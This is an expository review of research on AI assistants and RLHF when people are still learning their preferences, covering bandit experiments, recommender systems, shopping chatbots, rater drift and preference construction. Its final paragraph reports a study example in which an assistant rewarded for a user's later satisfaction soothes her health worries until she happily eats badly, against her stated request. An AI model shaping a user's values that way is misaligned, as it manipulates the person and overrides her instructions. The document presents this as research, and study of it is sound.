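The learners in Chan and colleagues' experiments were all programs, but *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested assistance on 52 people recruited online. Participants played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. Before each pull, they named a machine, saw which one a program suggested, and pulled whichever they liked. The programs could use the payoffs and couldn't override anyone, so the study tests advice to learners but not inference from their choices.

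One program followed the standard upper confidence bound rule. Another used the same rule but steadily shrank its margins for uncertainty to zero by the last pull. Two more picked the option with the best average so far, except that one chose at random 10% of the time and the other 90%.

People playing alone had an average regret of 23, and the shrinking-margin program alone had 22. Together, they did better than either did alone. Among the 21 participants who tended to explore early and then settle, regret fell to 16 with this program.

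A stronger program wasn't always a better adviser. The standard upper confidence bound program had a regret of 23 when it worked alone, compared with 36 for the program that made 10% of its choices at random, but people did about equally well with advice from either.

After seeing a suggestion that differed from their own choice, participants switched to it only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game. But the suggestions did affect their later choices. Without help, participants took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the shrinking-margin program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when its suggestions were on screen. An assistant that counts only the suggestions people take immediately would greatly underestimate its influence.

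Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with a program that explores the way they do. Among the 31 participants who kept exploring at a steady rate, 39% got their best result with the 10%-random program and 16% with the shrinking-margin one. But the researchers sorted participants into groups by hand, and this group's average regret was about the same with both programs.

A robot can also fit its help to data on how people learn. For *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), researchers recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot remotely and fitted a model of how they learned. A robot then used the model to teach 10 others, at first exaggerating the bias in its movements so that they would learn to expect that bias. This makes sense for teaching a skill, because the robot's designers know how it moves, but a film service can't exaggerate a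 taste that neither it nor the viewer has discovered.

An assistant could also narrow a person's options without choosing for her. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people who chose from a program's shortlist of actions did better than unaided people or the program alone. The study wasn't about people who are still discovering their preferences, and a shortlist might leave out the option they most need to try.

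### Recommending things to people who don't yet know them

A recommendation service faces a problem close to the assistive bandit, since it sees what people choose but rarely how much they enjoy it. Yao and colleagues (2021) model a user who accepts a recommendation unless her experience, allowing for her uncertainty, suggests that some other kind of item is clearly better. An acceptance reveals little about her preferences because she may just be curious. A refusal is more informative, though an early one may result from bad luck with the few items she has tried.

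Their system therefore works in two stages. It first recommends each kind of item until she refuses it, and repeats this cycle until she has accepted enough items for her opinions to be reliable. It then keeps recommending whichever kind she has accepted least often, dropping any kind she refuses, until only one is left.

The wait is long. Suppose there are ten kinds of video and she explores by the standard upper confidence bound rule. By Yao and colleagues' formula, she must accept 200 recommendations before the second stage has a 90% chance of finding her favourite, and 2,000 for a 99% chance. If the system could see her payoffs, cutting the error from 10% to 1% would only about double the number of recommendations. Yao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this steeper growth when the person is still learning.

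Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, describe a vicious circle that can arise when a system offers a user two items at a time and observes which one she picks. If early recommendations happen to favour one type of film, she learns mostly about that type, her choices reflect this, and the system recommends more of it. When the system offers the film she would like best, she may turn it down because she knows too little about films like it, so the pattern continues.

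The system keeps a set of preferences the person might have and looks for a pair of items where her choice would rule out a large part of that set. If she has tried enough similar items for her choice to be useful, the system offers her the pair and uses her choice to narrow the set. If not, it first offers items of the kinds she has tried least and ignores her choices between them. After a fixed period, it recommends only the items that seem best.

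Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(1/2 + γ). The value of γ ranges from 0 for a user who learns efficiently to 1/2 for one who never gets close to the truth. Halving the limit on average regret takes 4 times as many rounds at γ = 0 and 16 times as many at γ = 1/4. At γ = 1/2, the average may not fall at all. The system doesn't need the user's exact learning rule, which makes this approach less fragile than the trained assistants of Chan and colleagues. But it does need a limit on how slowly the user learns, and Yao and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data.

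### AI shopping assistants

Unlike earlier recommendation systems, modern chatbots can explain an unfamiliar option before anyone tries it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied whether they do. Their model of a user divides a product's features into three kinds. The user can state her preference on some, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For others she needs to see examples, and for technical ones, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation.

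In a study of 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after examples and in 75% after explanations. The researchers counted any answer as a preference, so these figures don't show whether people would have kept that preference or been happy with the sweater.

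Saracay and colleagues then had five AI models help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each model could talk with a shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items. It succeeded if the shopper picked the item that matched all her preferences, including those she hadn't yet formed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but the shopper picked it only 27.6% of the time when the two had to work out her preferences together. In these conversations, no model exceeded 56% for any type of product.

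The models mostly treated the shoppers as already informed. They asked many questions and showed examples but typically didn't give technical explanations. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and then searched the catalogue at length for a shopper who still didn't know what she wanted. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of examples with complete lists of features, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving models the shopper's past ratings made little difference.

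Newer models may do better, but real shoppers may be harder to help than the simulated ones, who formed a preference after a single suitable example or explanation and never forgot it or changed their minds. Developers can also train models to give this kind of help. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains them with simulated users who work out what they want during the conversation, and reports that the improvements held up with real users.

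### Who pays for the exploring?

When an assistant explores on someone's behalf, she gives up something now for a benefit that may never come. Suppose an assistant started from the same uniform prior as the woman who gave up on U after one try. It would now expect U to yield one third of a point on average, so each further try would lose her an expected one sixth of a point. Knowing U's true average would gain her an expected 1/24 of a point per later choice, because there is a 25% chance that U is better than K. If ten tries were enough to learn that average, they would lose her 1.7 points, and she would need 40 more choices to make up the loss. That is about two months of weekday lunches, so the experiment makes sense for cafés but not for surgeons or houses.

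There is a 75% chance that K is the better option, in which case the tries leave her slightly worse off and give her only reassurance. An assistant that helps people on average will leave many of them slightly worse off, which is a reason to ask them first.

In the assistive bandit, the assistant can override her suggestion without asking her. A real booking app could instead show her that she has tried the Bell only once and offer to book it again. But if she can refuse every time, she may do so because of the same mistaken estimate that the assistant is trying to correct, as in Yao and colleagues' vicious circle. She could agree in advance to let the app choose one lunch in twenty, and stop whenever she likes. This limits how many bad lunches she risks and still gives her the experience she needs. She could also rule out some choices, such as restaurants for her wedding anniversary.

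Helping a person learn can make someone else worse off. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse an algorithm that decides which medical tests a doctor sees. In their example, the doctor greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests. If the algorithm withholds that test, her prediction error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. If it shows her all three, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient, but she learns from the case and makes no error afterwards. Showing her all three therefore gives a lower total error over three or more patients. However, the first patient gets a worse prediction for the benefit of later patients, and the doctor's agreement to this does not count as the patient's.

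What the doctor can learn also depends on the algorithm. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) describes a related model in which her understanding of a test likewise improves only when the algorithm shows her its result.

Recommendation services can similarly make some users worse off to help others. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) shows that once a service is moderately good, users tend to follow it blindly. The service then learns nothing from their choices, so its remaining mistakes persist for a very long time. One remedy in the paper lowers the payoffs of early users so that the service learns quickly and serves later users better. An early user who agreed to experiments for her own benefit hasn't agreed to be made worse off for the benefit of later users.

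Consent is harder to define when influence is gradual. Pandya and colleagues' participants could reject every suggestion and nearly always did, but the suggestions still changed how they played. Noti and colleagues note that their mathematics is the same for an algorithm that simplifies a problem for a doctor and one that manipulates her, since both select information to suit her current beliefs. They think it reasonable to introduce her to a new blood test, but not to steer her towards costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. An assistant that helps a person explore her tastes may also change what she values, and her agreement beforehand doesn't show whether she would welcome that change.

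## Do people who rate AI outputs also learn as they rate?

Raters also make choices, and a new rater is a beginner at judging answers. But a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula gives every comparison equal weight, whether it is a rater's first or last and whoever made it. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out that several well-known projects assumed a single teacher even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Their method lets reliability (β) differ between raters but keeps each rater's β fixed over time.

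As raters learn, the answers they rate also change. *Llama 2* (2023) collected new comparisons of answers from the latest version of its chatbot before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate on answers unlike those it has seen. A rater who stays for several rounds therefore gains experience while the chatbot improves.

### What pooling does to a changed criterion

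Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers, one long and one short. At first she values thoroughness, so the long answer is worth 2 points more to her and she picks it 88% of the time. After 500 pairs she decides that the extra length is padding, and from then on the short answer is worth 2 points more. Over all 1,000 pairs she picks long and short answers equally often, so the reward model assigns no value to length, even though she cared about it throughout.

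If she changes her mind after 700 pairs instead, she picks the long answer 65% of the time overall. The model then scores long answers 0.63 points higher, and a chatbot trained on it will write the padding she now dislikes.

The error also spreads to criteria she never changed. Suppose accuracy is always worth 2 points to her, every pair differs in both accuracy and length, and the accurate answer is longer in half the pairs. Before she changes her mind, she picks the accurate answer 98% of the time when it is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter. Afterwards, these figures swap. If she changes her mind halfway through, she picks the accurate answer in 74% of both kinds of pair overall, and the model's estimate of what accuracy is worth to her is 1.05 points, about half the true value.

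Adding more raters won't correct this if most of them change in the same direction, just as pooling learners didn't help when most of them had given up on U. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the pooled data as an average over the states that raters were in when they judged:

pooled P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = average over states s of P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, s)

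Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis about stress and a plan for testing it, but their formula applies equally well to learning. If every new rater starts out favouring long answers and takes 500 of her 1,000 pairs to stop, a thousand raters will produce the same wrong value for length as one rater would.

### Working out criteria by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software developers grade a language model's output. Most of them checked lists of names that the model had extracted from tweets. The developers gave each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and talked through their reasons, while a program called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks.

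Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of only most items. Another couldn't decide whether to let the model take "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this pattern, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out what those criteria are by grading.

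Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Grades can therefore be consistent even when the rater's criteria have changed.

This is good evidence of learning because the participants explained why they changed their minds. But there were only nine of them, and they were setting their own standards. It's also unclear whether the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule had discovered what they wanted or had settled for what the model could do.

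Paid raters usually apply someone else's standards, and they have to learn those too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions, favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A rater who reads one of those answers learns a fact about the task and will judge the next such case differently, so her later judgements are better evidence of what the researchers want. Everyone in the chat room can read the same answer, so this learning also tends to move raters in the same direction.

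Ordinary users also learn what they want during a single conversation. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people formed and refined their goals while using a chatbot. *DiscoverLLM* points out that asking a user what tone she wants is useless if she doesn't yet know. Its models learn to offer varied options while a user's wishes are unclear and to refine one option once those wishes are clearer. On writing and drawing tasks, the models scored over 10% higher than the alternatives, with conversations up to 40% shorter. A user who is still working out what she wants may apply different criteria when she gives a thumbs-up to the second reply and to the tenth.

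### Other reasons why ratings change

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed ratings from 50 people who had each watched programs learn to play three computer games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide and seek. The raters continuously moved a slider to show how well the program was doing, for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other games. Ji and Chen found that the same person had often given very different ratings to nearly identical clips from different points in a session.

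They suspect that people reward a program for exploring at first and later expect it to get results. That would be a change of criterion, but their plots show only that the ratings vary, not that they move in a particular direction. Each clip is only three frames long, and a rater who remembers that the program has already searched a corner has good reason to rate it lower for going back, even if the frames look the same as before.

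The raters may also have been responding to the program's progress. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. Participants scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50. For two rounds, one group saw a dog that walked straight across the forbidden squares, another saw one that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The first step of the detour received an average score of 9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares, −18.3 from those who had seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

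Tiredness can't explain the difference, since all three groups scored the same step at the same point in the session. Nor had anyone's goal for the dog changed. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people score an action against what the learner usually does:

score for action a = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the learner can expect in situation s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. If a dog usually earns 2 points and a step would bring it 3, the step scores +1. Once the dog usually earns 5, the same step scores −2. An observer that treated these scores as a reward function would infer that the trainer no longer liked the step.

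Comparisons should avoid this problem, because V(s) is the same for both options and cancels out. But raters' beliefs about an AI system can affect their comparisons in another way. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips of a self-driving car. Before starting, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

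After quality checks, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only the answers participants had given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either.

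These raters could all have wanted a car that arrives quickly without hitting anyone, but disagreed about what this car could do. The researchers changed the raters' beliefs with a video, but someone who rates a system for months will also see it fail or improve. Her comparisons could then shift because she has learned about the system, even if her criteria stay the same.

Some raters get worse as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. The decline is obvious because each photograph has a correct label. But if someone's preference between two poems changes over an afternoon, nobody can look up whether her taste or her attention has changed.

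Some ratings may never have reflected an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings. In 136 of 683 pairs of scores, the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 such conflicts over identical exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot, and only one to a genuine view that hadn't yet settled.

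That last figure may understate how much raters learn. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the conflicts mainly by content, reasonably assuming that people don't have strong feelings about a greeting. But a new rater might score a greeting at 50 because she finds it dull, then at 100 once she learns that the scale measures whether the reply is appropriate. To tell learning from noise, researchers would need to check whether her later scores stay at the new level.

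### What can be done about it?

One remedy is to let people practise before their ratings count, so that they can find their own criteria. Two of Shankar and colleagues' nine participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. Another said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead trained people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes they use. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost a point per move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Some participants learned to judge a clip by the points the vehicle earned in it, and others by how far its moves fell short of the best ones available. Training brought their answers close to the rule they had learned. In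 a follow-up where participants had to apply the rule to a new task, training had no effect for one of the two rules, possibly because it had worn people out. Rewording the question was less tiring but worked only for some rules in some settings.

Ji and Chen address this by comparing only ratings that a person gave close together. They take ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and turn them into 45 comparisons, counting two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model trained on these comparisons continues to train the program after the person leaves. With the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests, this method worked better than fitting the raw ratings in all three games. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Another version, in which the 50 raters' models voted on each comparison, did best in all three games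 and beat expert-designed rewards in two. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the time windows.

Short windows work well when a rater becomes stricter. Suppose she first gives good clips 0.8 and bad ones 0.4, and later 0.3 and −0.1. In the raw ratings, an early bad clip scores higher than a late good one, but within any five seconds the good clips score higher. The method doesn't help if she reverses a criterion. If she prefers exploring in the first minute and heading straight for the treasure in the ninth, the early and late windows produce contradictory comparisons, and the reward model pools them as it did with the long and short answers.

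Asking people to judge old items again can reveal whether their preferences have reversed. A rater who steadily prefers one answer by 2 points will repeat her earlier choice 79% of the time, but a rater whose preference has reversed will repeat it only 21% of the time. A few dozen repeats are enough to distinguish the two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for the same purpose.

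Smaller shifts are harder to detect. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. Each was shown 80 examples a second time without being told, and they gave the same label to 61 and 67 of them. The second annotator labelled two batches on different days, and the share of examples from 2026 marked annoying rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second. Only two of this annotator's repeated examples changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few to distinguish a real shift from chance. The study was fairly safe from such drift because the examples came in random order, so a stricter mood affected every group of papers alike. Developers who collect ratings in rounds don't have that protection, because their raters are always most experienced when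 they rate the newest chatbot.

Repeats can also lead developers to remove the wrong raters. A rater who changed her mind once, for good reasons, may look as inconsistent as one who clicks at random. Removing both would throw away the first rater's later judgements, which may be the best in the data.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, keep all the judgements but give older ones less weight. A judgement from time t counts for

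γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95 and 100 time steps, a judgement 20 steps older than the latest counts 36% as much. For the rater who turned against long answers halfway through, the second half of the record would get 93% of the weight. The model would then favour short answers by 1.56 points. The true figure is 2, and equal weighting gives 0.

Son and colleagues tested this by having one reward model label the earlier comparisons and a different one label the later ones. When the switch happened late and reversed most of the labels, their method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting current preferences than standard training. When preferences changed gradually, the advantage was over 10 points in one test. The two methods did equally well when preferences didn't change. Telling the chatbot the date of each comparison made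 little difference.

No people took part in these tests, and the method could go wrong with real raters in two ways. It assumes that a rater's latest judgement is the best one, which isn't true when the rater is tired. It also weights judgements by date rather than by each rater's experience, so if a company hires a hundred raters in the final week, the beginners' judgements get the most weight. Counting from each rater's first day would fix this, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets don't reliably identify raters, even though many include timestamps.

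A developer could also ask about whatever a person has left unclear. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. If the person keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to its distance from people, the robot shows two movements that differ in that distance and asks the person to focus on it when choosing between them. In simulations with few questions, targeting the questions this way did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing them. In a user study, targeting the questions and asking people to focus each improved the result, and the two worked better together.

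Developers could do the same for the rater in the example by showing her new pairs that differ only in length. But Merker and colleagues assume that the person already knows how much she cares about each feature and was just attending to something else. A rater who has never thought about length may form a view because she was asked. Her answer would then reflect a view she really holds, but it wouldn't explain her earlier choices.

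### Does this harm the models that people use?

Nobody seems to have directly shown that a chatbot turned out worse because its raters were learning. Each existing study provides only part of the evidence.

Ji and Chen used real ratings and trained programs that played better once they allowed for shifts over time. But their programs played games, and the shifts may not have been learning. Son and colleagues trained a language model but simulated the change in preferences. Dandekar and colleagues measured how a rater's false beliefs about an agent affected its score, but only in a simulated grid. The agent made random moves at a set rate, and the simulated rater assumed a rate that could be wrong. An agent that made no random moves scored 7.92 when the rater knew this and 3.49 when the rater thought that 10% of its moves were random. Correct beliefs gave the best score at three of the four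 true rates they tried, but at 10% the agent did better when the rater assumed that it made no random moves.

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to showing an effect on real safety data. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of the prompts. They say it is still unknown whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

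Most existing datasets can't show whether raters learn as they rate, because they seldom include the same person judging the same answer twice, or record what she had already seen and how long she had been rating. A company could find out by having new raters judge a set of answers in their first week and again in their tenth, training a chatbot on each set of judgements, and asking the experienced raters which chatbot they prefer. The answers would have to be the same both times, since raters who saw a better chatbot's answers in week ten might change their standards for that reason alone.

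## What if people are learning what to value?

Every method so far for interpreting learners assumes that the reward function R stays the same while the person learns about it. Of the four kinds of learning, only learning what to value seemed to conflict with this assumption, as with the choir singer who joined for company and came to care about the music. Some psychologists think the problem is much more widespread, because people often have no settled preference about ordinary things until someone asks them. If they are right, an observer that infers R from a beginner's choices might be inferring something that didn't exist when she started.

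### Is there a taste to discover?

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but must find out what they are. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, quotes Plott's description of rationality as a "process of discovery". In this view, people make biased choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect their underlying preferences.

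Bandit models assume much the same thing, and lock-in is a problem for both. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig conclude in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) that choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on a person's true preferences. In an online experiment reported in *Preference discovery* (2025), participants had to find out their own tastes for made-up goods. They learned most of these tastes but not all, and most of their choice reversals happened in the early rounds.

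The experimenters had assigned those tastes, so there was certainly something to discover. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct their preferences for real goods while answering questions about them. That would explain why two ways of asking for the same information can produce opposite answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in 1973 with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. Bet A offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. Bet B offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen A asked for more money for B. An observer would infer a higher reward for A from these gamblers' choices, but a higher reward for B from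 their prices.

In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. Although the amounts were arbitrary, each student's amounts were sensible relative to one another, and nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would hear it again for either 10 or 50 cents. The 10-cent group then asked for about 40 cents on average to hear it again, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60.

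Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found the effect of the digits again, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only a very weak effect for common goods and none for lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The original figures are probably too high.

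The casino result has held up better. In 1979, Plott himself and David Grether tried to show that such reversals would disappear in a better-controlled experiment with real money, but they persisted. Sugden adds that in experiments he ran with colleagues around 2000, people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after doing the same task repeatedly for money.

Some choices may reveal a preference that a person already has, while others help create one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research on how choosing something can make people like it more. This happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as a beginner's usually is. Someone who has drunk coffee for thirty years has a taste that an observer can try to identify, but someone choosing her first coffee may partly create her taste by choosing.

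The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position between Plott's and Slovic's in emails that Sugden has published. He wrote that people give inconsistent answers but sometimes know which answer better represents them. He gave the example of a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes after considering the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said yes and kept to it. Kahneman inferred that people identified more with their answer about the cash.

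This suggests showing a person her conflicting choices and asking which one she stands by, as a practical check, though it doesn't always work. Kahneman also described asking people to choose between medical programmes presented first by lives saved and then by lives lost. When they saw that their answers conflicted, they had no idea which to keep. He stressed that both observations were informal. Sugden doubts that people's views about their "true self" are any more stable than their other preferences.

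### Discovery and change can look the same

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) also uses durian, which some people love and others find revolting, as an example of a taste that people can't discover just by thinking. Russell contrasts this with a player of the board game Go who is unsure which of two positions is better. The player has all the information but can't work through the consequences.

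In Russell's example, the first bite reveals a fact about the person that was already true. With coffee, it is harder to tell whether drinking it reveals a liking or creates one. Suppose tea is always worth 0 to a woman, and she chooses between tea and coffee by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. In one version, coffee has always been worth 1 to her, but she expects it to be worth −1, and each cup moves her estimate halfway to 1. In the other, coffee is worth −1 to her at first, she knows this, and each cup moves its value to her halfway to 1.

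| Cups so far | Discovery: her estimate (the true value is always 1) | Change: what coffee is worth to her | Chance that she picks coffee, in either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 82% |

Every possible record of her choices has the same probability in both versions, so her choices can't reveal which version is true. But the difference matters to an assistant deciding whether to suggest coffee. If she is discovering her taste, her first three cups are worth 3 points. If her taste is changing, they are worth −1, 0 and 0.5, and she would have been better off with tea.

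Other evidence could help, and the simplest way to get it is to ask her, straight after the first cup, how it was. If she is discovering her taste, she should be pleasantly surprised, whereas if her taste is changing, the cup should be as bad as she expected. Her answer is only as reliable as her memory and honesty, and if Slovic is right, asking her may itself shape her opinion.

Researchers could also randomly assign the order in which people try things. People with the same fixed taste should end up preferring the same things whatever the order, as long as the experimenters prevent lock-in by making everyone keep sampling. If different orders still leave lasting differences, experience has probably shaped the taste itself.

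In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show how hard it is to interpret real records. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as how many dependent children the patient has. They analyzed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult.

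Some of this was surely noise, but probably not all. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but slips independent of time wouldn't produce it.

Many participants relied on fewer of the eight facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a machine should learn from their later choices. Or they may have been tired and looking for short cuts, in which case it should learn from their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Averaging a person's choices doesn't avoid the problem, since models trained on a person's own choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people whose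 answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people.

### Experiences and concepts that change the chooser

The same difficulty arises with decisions that matter far more than coffee, including those that shape a whole life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two things an experience can do. It can teach someone what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and it can change what she cares about. Tasting durian does the first, and Paul argues that having a child often does both.

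When people are still learning what to value, it is hard to apply the usual account of rational choice, in which a person compares how much she would value each outcome. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't imagine what it would be like. Even if she could, becoming a parent might change what she cares about, and she would have to decide whether to judge the outcome by her present values or her future ones.

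She could ask parents, or look at surveys of how satisfied they are. Paul objects that averages over other people don't tell her how she would find parenthood, and that relying on them alone would leave her own point of view out of a very personal decision. She could instead choose according to whether she wants to find out who she would become. Data on thousands of parents could still help an assistant, perhaps letting it predict her later satisfaction better than she can. But even a perfect prediction that she would be glad afterwards wouldn't settle whether the assistant should give her later gladness more weight than her present reluctance.

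People can also come to value new things by acquiring new concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know what one is. A naive observer could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The paper tests a similar case in simulated mazes. A person preferred a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but in some mazes she could reach the bakery only through unlocked buildings, and she didn't realise that she could walk through them. She therefore reached the bakery in only one maze out of three in the relevant test.

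A standard IRL observer again treated missing knowledge as a preference and wrongly inferred that she liked fast food better. A second observer, which estimated her understanding of the maze together with her rewards, correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same journeys were much closer to those of the second observer.

In the experiment, however, what the person wanted never changed, and someone could have helped her by pointing out the unlocked doors. Rane and colleagues also make a stronger claim, which the experiment doesn't test, that a person's concepts limit what she can value. This matters for the choir singer, who in his first year can't pick out the alto line from the other voices and so can't prefer performances in which it is in tune. If the observer writes the singer's reward function in terms of things the singer can recognise,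 the function has no term for the alto line, so there is no hidden number to find. An observer that includes the term anyway, and sets it to what the singer will care about in his third year, has already chosen to serve the third-year singer over the first-year one.

### Which stage of the person should count?

Suppose the woman who learns to like coffee really does change her taste, and she drinks four cups. By her original taste, the cups are worth −4 points in total. By her taste when she drinks each one, they are worth −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, or 0.25 in total. By her taste after the fourth cup, when each coffee is worth 0.875 to her, the four cups are worth 3.5. So an assistant has reason to discourage her, to be almost indifferent or to encourage her, depending on which taste counts.

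One answer is to serve the preferences she has now. She is the person giving the instructions, and following her present preferences rules out improving her against her will. But those preferences may come from ignorance, addiction or a lack of opportunities, and an assistant that always acts on them could stop her from growing out of them. Defenders can reply that present preferences often include a wish to change. People sign up for courses in subjects they can't yet appreciate, and an assistant that serves such a person will help her learn. This reply works well only for people who want to change.

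Another answer is to serve her later preferences, because by then she will know more. But an assistant can influence those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

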